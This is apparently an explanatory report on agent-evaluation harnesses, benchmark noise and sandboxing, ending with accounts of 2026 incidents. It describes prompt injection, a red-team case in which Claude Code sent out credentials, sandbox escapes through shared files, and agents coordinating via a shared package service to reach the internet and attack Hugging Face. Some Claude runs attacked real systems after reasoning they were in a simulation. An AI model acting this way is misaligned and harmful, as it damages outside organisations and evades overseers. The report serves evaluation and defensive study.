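Suppose an evaluator wants to turn the broken log program into a Harbor task. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, a task is a folder with an instruction for the agent, a settings file, a recipe for building a container, a test script and, optionally, a reference solution. Before testing any agent, the evaluator can have Harbor run the reference solution to check that the task is solvable.

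Harbor then builds the container and starts the agent. Most agents, including Claude Code and Codex, run inside the container, while Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, runs outside and sends keystrokes to a terminal inside it. An agent inside the container brings its own tools, but it uses some of the memory meant for the task and needs a network connection to reach its model.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which AISI considers one of Inspect's distinguishing features. For example, if the model asks for a list of the files in a folder, the tool's code runs in Inspect's own process. It runs `ls` in the sandbox, and Inspect returns the output to the model.

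When a command fails, either the agent or the harness has to handle the failure. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect reports expected errors, such as a missing file or a command that ran out of time, to the model, which can try something else. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to the container, ends the attempt, and Inspect does not report it to the model.

Some of Inspect's safeguards can also affect the agent's work. If a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect keeps only the end of the output and doesn't raise an error. It may also retry a command that timed out, up to twice, because container services can be unreliable. Retrying `ls` is harmless, but retrying a command that adds a row to a database might add the row twice, so a tool's developer can turn retries off.

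The harness also has to stop agents that would otherwise run forever. Evaluators can limit the agent's time or tokens. They can also limit the number of messages or turns, as AISI describes for Inspect, where a turn is one reply from the model. Evaluators also set how much processor time and memory the container can use.

Internet access affects scores because it lets an agent install a missing library or look up a published answer. Inspect's automatically generated Docker set-up has no network access, but a custom set-up replaces it and allows internet access unless the evaluator blocks it. Harbor allows full access unless the task's settings restrict it. Harbor's *Network Policy* explains how to choose different rules for the agent's work and for scoring. If the sandbox provider can't enforce the chosen rule, Harbor refuses to run the attempt.

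When the agent stops, Harbor copies the tests into the container and runs the test script, which writes a number to a file, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Since May 2026, the script can also run in a second sandbox that receives only the files named in the task's settings (Harbor (2026)). This separates the script from the agent, but a script in the second sandbox can't inspect programs the agent left running, so a task that asks for a working web server would need some other check.

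Finally, Harbor saves the settings, the result, the logs from the agent and the grader, and any files the evaluator asked to keep. It also converts the logs of different agents into a common transcript format so evaluators can compare them.

A unit-test runner does a simpler job than an evaluation harness. The programmer has chosen the code and the inputs, so a second run should give the same result, and programmers treat a test that fails only occasionally as a fault to fix. In a question-and-answer benchmark, the evaluator sends the model a question and scores the reply, and the computer running the benchmark doesn't affect that score, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* points out. The computer can affect an agent's score, because the agent installs libraries, runs programs and reacts to the results. If the container is short of memory, the agent faces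 a harder task than the one in the instruction.

### How memory changes a score

Anthropic measured this effect after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of its attempts failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Container software has two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended a single amount of memory for each task. Anthropic set both to that amount, so a brief spike above it was enough to end an attempt. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

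Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resource ceiling | Attempts with infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (within noise) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

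Between 1× and 3×, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes. Anthropic found that most of the attempts that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway. Its better evidence for this comes from looking at what the agents were doing before they crashed. The small change in the score is weak evidence. If crashes were equally likely in attempts that would have succeeded and those that would have failed, and the agent otherwise solved 60% of the tasks, cutting the crash rate by 3.7 percentage points would raise the score by 2.2 points, about as much as it actually rose.

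Above 3×, the score rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every attempt that avoided such an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase would still have another cause. With more memory, agents could install large libraries and run heavy test suites, and so solve tasks they couldn't before.

In one task, the agent must fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some language models begin by installing Python's standard data-science libraries, which uses up the container's memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions and succeed. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first works only if the memory limit is high enough. A tight limit can therefore change which model scores highest, as well as lowering scores overall.

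The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and raising the memory to five times the baseline improved the score by 1.54 points. The direction of the effect was the same for several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved amount and the ceiling for each task, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount achieved this. Harbor doesn't yet fully support this recommendation because each task has only one memory figure. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, the evaluator can treat that figure as a reservation, a ceiling or both, but choosing "both" recreates the strict setting that caused Anthropic's crashes.

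### Time-outs, slow servers and failed downloads

A time limit can penalise an agent for delays at the model's provider. Suppose an agent needs 150 replies from its model and has 45 minutes. If each reply takes 10 seconds, the agent waits 25 minutes and has 20 left for running commands. If the servers are busy and each reply takes 20 seconds, the replies alone take 50 minutes and the agent fails. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, but didn't measure by how much.

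Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely removed time pressure. Its new limits are based on runs in which agents had plenty of resources, and every task has an eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely or never reach that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum reply length. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Terminal-Bench did not enable a setting that allows longer replies, so Sonnet's score may partly reflect that choice.

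Tasks can also break after release. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI, some depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave correct solutions too little time or memory to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. The container can change too. The name of Inspect's default container image can refer to a newer version after an update, so two evaluators with identical settings files may run different software. They can prevent this by specifying the image's digest, a code that identifies one exact version.

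A failed download can turn a correct solution's score into a zero. Harbor's sample test script uses a single command to fetch and run the testing program, and it records a 0 if that command fails for any reason. A network fault during the download therefore gets the same score as a wrong answer. Evaluators can avoid this by using the separate scoring sandbox with the testing program already installed.

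### How much is chance?

Even with a perfect set-up, a score is only an estimate. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work the benchmark represents, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%. With only 66 tasks, the number in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the standard error of a single run would be 6 points.

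Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than giving each agent different tasks, because neither gets an easier set. Suppose the agents get different results on 10% of the 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. If each agent had different tasks, it would be 3.1 points. An evaluator needs both agents' results on each task to calculate the smaller figure, and many reports leave these out.

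Part of this error comes from the agent's unpredictability. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on individual SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that many tasks pass in some runs and fail in others. If each of these tasks had an even chance of success and the rest always gave the same result, there would have to be about 225 of them among the 500. The number would be lower if something affected many tasks at once, such as a slow server during one run.

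Repeating the whole benchmark averages out this variation but leaves the error from the choice of tasks. For an agent with a true score of 60% and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, running 500 tasks five times instead of once reduces the total standard error from 2.2 to about 1.7 points. Unlimited runs of the same tasks would reduce it only to 1.6 points.

Infrastructure failures bias scores downward. If the harness causes 3% of attempts to fail at random, an agent that should solve 60% of the tasks has an expected score of 0.60 × 0.97 = 58.2%. Testing more tasks makes the result more precise but doesn't remove this bias. If a second evaluator has a failure rate of 0.5%, the same agent's expected score there is 59.7%, which is 1.5 points higher.

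Evaluators can leave the failed attempts out or repeat them, which restores the 60% if the failures are random. But an agent may crash its container by using too much memory, and repeating that attempt hides a real weakness, at least on a computer with the same amount of memory. In a sample configuration, Harbor does not automatically retry after time-outs, missing score files or safety refusals. A different retry rule could change the same agent's score.

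### What nine institutes found

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested many of these choices together. The institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models, so they identified the models only by letters.

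One part of the exercise used Inspect to run two sets of security puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and the harder Cybench (40 tasks). Two openly available models, E and F, attempted each task ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes had little effect. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool did not significantly affect success. Agents that lost their Python tool usually ran Python from the shell instead. Raising the temperature clearly reduced Model E's success but left Model F largely unaffected. (The summary at the end of the report switches the two models.) The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect.

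Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It had often been repeating the same steps. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend testing several limits in advance and choosing one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping. Both models were fairly weak at these tasks, so a stronger agent might benefit more from extra tokens.

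Chance affected the results on many tasks. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. Uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The score also depends heavily on how an evaluator combines the attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

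Seah and colleagues also searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of faults in the environment, such as time-outs and unavailable services. Such signs appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, both agents failed all ten times after the sandbox couldn't find the server that held a file, although a person could download the file with a browser. In another, the instructions gave a file's name as `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

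The percentages show how often a fault appeared, so they overstate how often a fault caused the failure. The search matched phrases such as "Timeout", which can also appear when an agent's own program is slow, and agents could solve the tasks in other ways despite a fault. The faults may still have lowered the scores, and the researchers suggest considering whether to exclude tasks where faults repeatedly lead to failure.

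### When a model is the judge

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real effects. A test script can't easily check whether an agent behaved safely, so people and two language models judged the full transcripts.

The better of the two model judges disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The model judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges wrongly considered the request harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful job, then stopped to ask a question. The humans marked this as a failure, but some of the judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

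Some of the disagreement comes from unclear rules. People also disagreed about whether, for example, an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the names. The model judges' instructions caused problems too, because the first version listed only ways to fail, and some successful runs still received a failure label. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to test the judge's instructions before relying on them, and to agree in advance on what counts as a pass in each doubtful task.

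Harness faults can also make an agent look safer than it is. One agent passed 8 percentage points more of the privacy tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the transcripts found many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and suspected that the agent was less able to carry out harmful instructions in that language. If so, its safety score would fall as its Farsi improved. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because the institutes ran each test only once, and a single run of 156 tasks has a standard error of 4 points at a pass rate of about 50%.

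### What a report has to disclose

To reproduce a score, another evaluator needs more than the names of the model and the benchmark:

- the exact version of the model, its temperature and similar settings, and the scaffold
- the version of the benchmark and of its container images, and any tasks left out
- the reserved amounts and ceilings for memory and processor time, and how strictly the harness enforced them
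- the limits on time, tokens and turns, and the network access allowed
- the number of attempts per task, how the evaluator combined them, and how infrastructure failures counted
- the tests or judge used for scoring, including how often a model judge disagreed with people
- the result of each task, with an estimate of the uncertainty

Published reports often omit details needed to interpret or repeat a score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers report a score from a single run of each task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 published its recommended resources, but Anthropic got different scores because it enforced them more strictly. Seah and colleagues report their settings and results but don't name the models they used, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

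Terminal-Bench now publishes more detail than most benchmarks. Its leaderboard for version 2.1 lists the model, the scaffold, the date and a margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% (±2.3) in Claude Code and 80.5% (±2.3) in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% (±2.2) in Codex, so these results don't clearly show which model is better. The run data for version 4.0 are also public.

The benchmark's version numbers also show which old results remain usable. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or the agent's environment have changed and evaluators must run the agents again. If the second number changes, they only need to regrade the saved runs. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

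Harbor also checks whether results carry over from one harness to another. Before adding an existing benchmark, contributors run the same agents and models several times in both the original version and the Harbor version, and publish both averages with their standard errors.

Outside evaluators still can't control how fast a company's servers respond, or dedicate hardware to a test as the company can. Anthropic suggests running public evaluations at several times of day and on several days, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points until both set-ups are documented and match.

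## What does a sandbox protect against, and where does it fall short for agents?

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, and it gives every agent in an evaluation the same place to work. If the agent repairing the log program can reach only the project's folder, it could still ruin the project, but it couldn't delete the programmer's photographs or read her email.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, names three sources of harm: the user, the model and outside attackers. The user might approve a destructive command she doesn't understand. The model might delete another project's files to make room for its own. An attacker might plant instructions in something the agent reads. A sandbox limits the damage in all three cases because it restricts what the agent's commands can reach, regardless of why it runs them, whereas training and instructions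 only change what the model tends to do.

### From process restrictions to separate hardware

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs request access to these through system calls. If the kernel has a serious flaw, a program that can reach it through system calls may gain control of the whole computer.

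| Isolation | Shared with the host | Cost in speed and convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | Kernel, installed software and any files the rules allow | Almost no delay, but someone has to write the rules |
| Container | Kernel | Starts quickly, but needs an image containing the right software |
| gVisor | Hardware and, indirectly, a small part of the kernel | Starts quickly, but slows programs that make many system calls, and some don't run |
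| Small virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor | Starts a little more slowly, uses more memory and supports fewer devices |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor | Slow to start, with a large disk image and high memory use |
| Separate hardware | Only the network and any management systems | Ties up a whole computer, which is slow to set up and wipe |

The lightest method is to have the operating system restrict a process. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can write only inside the project folder, and the network is off by default. The agent can still use the compilers and libraries already on the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the rules also cover any program a command starts, and that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out any private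 file it can read, and an agent able to change any file could get around the network limits.

A container has its own files and list of processes, but its programs still make system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel between the two, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the calls itself. A gVisor sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds and needs little extra memory, according to the documentation for Ray, a system for running programs across many computers. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that its claude.ai chatbot runs on the company's servers.

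A virtual machine has a complete operating system with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among the virtual ones. Small virtual machines start faster because they leave out most simulated devices, such as displays. The University of Cambridge's guidebook for developers describes one for coding agents. The agent gets the project's files and its own copy of Docker, the container software, so it can build and run containers without controlling the host's copy.

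Full virtual machines can run a desktop or a different operating system. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's own computer. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

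In May 2026, the documentation of the open-source project agent-sandbox (2026) listed about 30 sandboxing projects for coding agents, 25 of which had changed in the previous 90 days.

The order in the table is only a rough guide to strength, because configuration matters as much as the technology. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes tests in which leading models could reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, whose test found that ordinary virtual machines also failed to contain agents with strong hacking skills. By contrast, the standard hypervisors and container software held across Anthropic's products, and the faults were in components the company had written itself. But agents doing office work probably seldom attack a hypervisor, whereas Trail of Bits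 tested a model specialised in cybersecurity.

### What an agent needs from its sandbox

Developers adopted containers largely for reproducibility. A container image packages a program with its libraries, so it runs the same way on different machines. The program is usually the developer's own, so confining it matters less. Malware analysts do need to confine the programs they study, but those programs have no legitimate work to do, so analysts can deny them all access, or give them a fake network, and erase the machine afterwards.

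Nobody knows in advance which commands an agent will run. To repair the log program, it may need to download a library, log in to the company's code server and query a database. Each of these permissions makes the agent more useful but also increases the damage it could do. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* says agents are hard to sandbox because evaluators can't easily predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

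An agent also reads text written by strangers, and a model can wrongly treat that text as instructions. For example, the web server's log records the addresses that visitors request, and a visitor could request an address containing a sentence meant for an AI assistant. When the agent prints the log, that sentence enters its prompt along with the programmer's request. AI Engineer, a conference site, credits Simon Willison with naming such attacks "prompt injection" in September 2022. In 2023, Greshake and collaborators demonstrated the indirect form, in which the attacker's text is in material that an application retrieves.

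Anthropic points out that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still fetch a file containing hostile instructions. A tool hosted by another company can also change after the user approves it. If an agent copies hostile text into its stored memory or instruction file, it will load that text again every time it starts.

Models have become better at resisting hostile instructions. On a Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, although the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. But a model's defences depend on what the user appears to want, so they help little when the hostile instructions come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud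 credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access work against such an attack.

### Openings the agent needs

Even a flawless hypervisor doesn't control what passes through the openings an agent needs for its work. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists cases from 2026 in which agents caused harm. In most of them, the agent used network access that someone had given it deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox.

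Network rules usually list permitted addresses, but a single address can offer many functions. Claude Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its rules allow that. An outside report showed that a user's files could leave by this route and end up in an attacker's account. Cowork now also checks that each request carries the session's own token. Anthropic now regards permission to contact an address as permission to use every function available there.

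Some tools don't use the sandbox's network. A model's provider may offer a web search that runs on the provider's servers, so an agent can search the internet even when its sandbox has no connection. Hawk, an evaluation system whose documentation METR publishes, has a strict setting in which the evaluator has to enable such searches separately.

Services shared between runs are another weak point. An evaluator may run hundreds of sandboxes with one shared store of software packages to avoid repeated downloads. If agents can write to the store, an agent in one run can leave information there for an agent in another. The runs are then no longer independent trials, even if nothing has reached the internet. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the one network service they were all allowed to use. Evaluators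 can give each run its own copy of a service or make the shared one read-only, but copies take up storage and some tasks need write access.

A password that an agent finds inside the sandbox also works outside it. Claude Code's web version therefore keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, as Cloudflare's design does for scripts. The agent's Git program logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy adds the real credential only after making checks, such as whether the agent is uploading to the permitted branch. According to METR, Hawk similarly uses a trusted process outside the agent's environment to call the model, and even that process holds a short-lived token instead of the provider's key.

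The files an agent produces also leave the sandbox, because the programmer wants to use them. When the agent finishes the log program, she may open the folder in her editor, build the project and commit the change. The programs she uses for these steps run with her full permissions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar, reports weaknesses of this kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

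According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar disputes that these flaws are hard to exploit, because although an attack requires a developer to trust a poisoned repository, developers who use coding agents face that risk every day. A stronger virtual machine wouldn't help, since the files leave through a folder that the user shares on purpose. Stopping the agent from changing files that other programs run automatically would help more, as would running the later steps in a sandbox. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them.

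### Permission prompts

Many coding agents also ask for the user's permission before a risky step. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

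This habit can easily form because each prompt interrupts the user, refusing it delays the work, and approving it nearly always turns out fine. But the 93% figure doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve almost all requests if almost all were harmless. A better test would include some dangerous requests and count how many people refuse them. The sabotage experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to that.

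With a sandbox, the agent can take most steps without asking, because they can't affect anything outside it. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. A session that used to produce 50 prompts would now produce about 8, and the user could give each more thought. But the figure measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show whether people judge the remaining prompts better or how much harm the sandbox prevents.

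Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They let it work and step in when it goes wrong. This approach depends on users noticing problems in time, which is harder when they run several agents at once.

Anthropic has also automated some of the decisions with Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model judges each command. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" ones, which go further than the user wanted. If an agent attempts ten overeager actions and the chance of catching each is independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

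The right balance between asking the user and setting a fixed boundary depends on who the user is. A software developer can usually tell whether a shell command is dangerous, so it makes sense to ask before running it. Most office workers can't, so Cowork has a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

### How to choose isolation for an evaluation

Evaluators can't rely on a person to approve each step, because they may run thousands of attempts. AISI's guidance, published with its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, has them consider three kinds of isolation separately:

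- *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code.
- *Host* isolation keeps the model from escaping to, or damaging, the computer that runs the sandbox.
- *Network* isolation controls which outside systems the model can contact.

The options from process restrictions to separate hardware only isolate the agent from the host. An agent in a strong virtual machine could still have unrestricted internet access. For the log-repair task, a container with the libraries already installed and no network might be enough. A hacking exercise with a capable model would need a virtual machine and a network that contains only the practice targets.

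AISI recommends stronger isolation for more capable models and riskier evaluations. Its toolkit includes Docker Compose for simpler set-ups, Kubernetes for larger ones that scale with demand, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests. The person accountable for the evaluation and the technical lead decide case by case. Inspect also has a "local" option that runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and AISI's *Sandboxes* warns evaluators to use it only if the evaluation is already running inside another sandbox.

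When AISI published the guidance, it was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was still researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes. The three-part scheme remains useful, but evaluators now need to choose stronger settings than the 2025 models required.

Hawk offers some of these choices as settings. In strict mode, evaluators must name each permitted host exactly, and Hawk rejects any pattern that would cover every address under a domain such as example.com. Evaluators can still allow access to the whole internet, but they have to do so explicitly. They can also cut off the network of a service that holds the scorer or the hidden tests, so that the agent can't reach that service.

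Blocking internet access doesn't stop an agent from learning about its surroundings. AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out what it could about where it was running. The sandbox had no outside access except through proxies to language models. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of the organisation's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Some clues came from names left in the network configuration. Evaluators should remove such details because they could help an attacker or reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

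### Is sandboxing enough?

The incidents of 2026 started a dispute about whether better sandboxes would have prevented them. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed the question in September, mostly by assessing other people's arguments. The events he describes offer evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the service they were allowed to use, so security updates alone would not have stopped them. But staff also saw an early warning and did nothing, and later left a known flaw unrepaired.

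*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two explanations for these incidents. Security practitioners mostly blame the companies involved for neglecting basic precautions. The AI safety community mostly sees a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and expects such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

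Alderson, who writes from a security perspective, had expected trouble from badly configured sandboxes on users' computers and was surprised to see it at leading AI companies. He suspects that their approach to security partly explains this. He thinks their safety work has focused on preventing objectionable behaviour, partly with classifiers that check what users send to a model.

In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) quotes an OpenAI developer who agrees that sandboxing is important but objects that training and testing agents is not as simple as "just put it in a sandbox". Akingscote thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's computer, but that security evaluations need a system of protections. Isolating the computation is only the first of the seven layers the article lists, and the others include resource limits, network rules,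 control over the agent's actions, and monitoring.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the camps. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved research problem. They would put additional money into control before alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

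A simple estimate shows why neither better alignment nor better containment makes the other unnecessary. If a developer does *N* runs, agents try to cross the sandbox boundary in a share *q* of them, and a share *b* of those tries succeed, the expected number of breaches is *Nqb*. With a million runs and *q* and *b* both at 0.1%, that is one breach. Better alignment lowers *q* and better containment lowers *b*, and a tenfold reduction in either cuts the expected number of breaches tenfold. But *b* rises as agents get better at hacking, and if agents can share what they find, one success makes later tries much more likely to succeed.

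## What went wrong in the 2026 incidents in which tested agents attacked real systems?

The estimate of *Nqb* breaches assumes that an agent has to get through a boundary before it can do harm outside. In the summer of 2026, three testers disclosed that their agents had attacked real systems, but only OpenAI's agents had to break through one. Anthropic had left its network open by mistake, and the UK's AISI had opened its network on purpose, so *b* was effectively 100%. (Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.)

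All three testers were measuring how well models can hack. Anthropic and AISI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, also ends with a flag, but the agent has to reach it through one particular weakness in a program. To measure the models' full ability, the testers switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. Since an agent in such a test is able to attack and has been told to, whether it does any harm depends mostly on which machine it attacks.

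### Anthropic's open network

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, the company found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-in.

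An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Falsely telling an agent that it is offline can be worse than telling it nothing. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so an agent that believes it is offline has some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. The three models differed in how they responded once evidence suggested that the systems were real.

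Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that by coincidence shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

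Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026.

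An internal research model couldn't reach its practice target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff collecting material for METR found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing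 else as serious.

The seven bad runs, out of so many, don't show how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them, because most of Anthropic's exercises really were offline and gave it no chance to attack anyone.

### OpenAI's shared package service

OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program on its own network that fetches packages and keeps copies. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described this service as the agents' only network access. But many runs shared the service, and agents could find anything other agents had left there.

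OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to get online through the package service, failed, and left a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

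OpenAI then had several chances to stop what followed:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account mentions no action in response, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
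- On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. Investigators found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness it had found, and resumed security evaluations on 7 July.

By 8 July, agents were online again through the rebuilt service. They also set up a new message board. The people leading the incident response had not yet grasped that the earlier board existed or why it mattered.

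Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not discover the connection until 20 July, the day after an alert about its own systems.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran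 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Faulty tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

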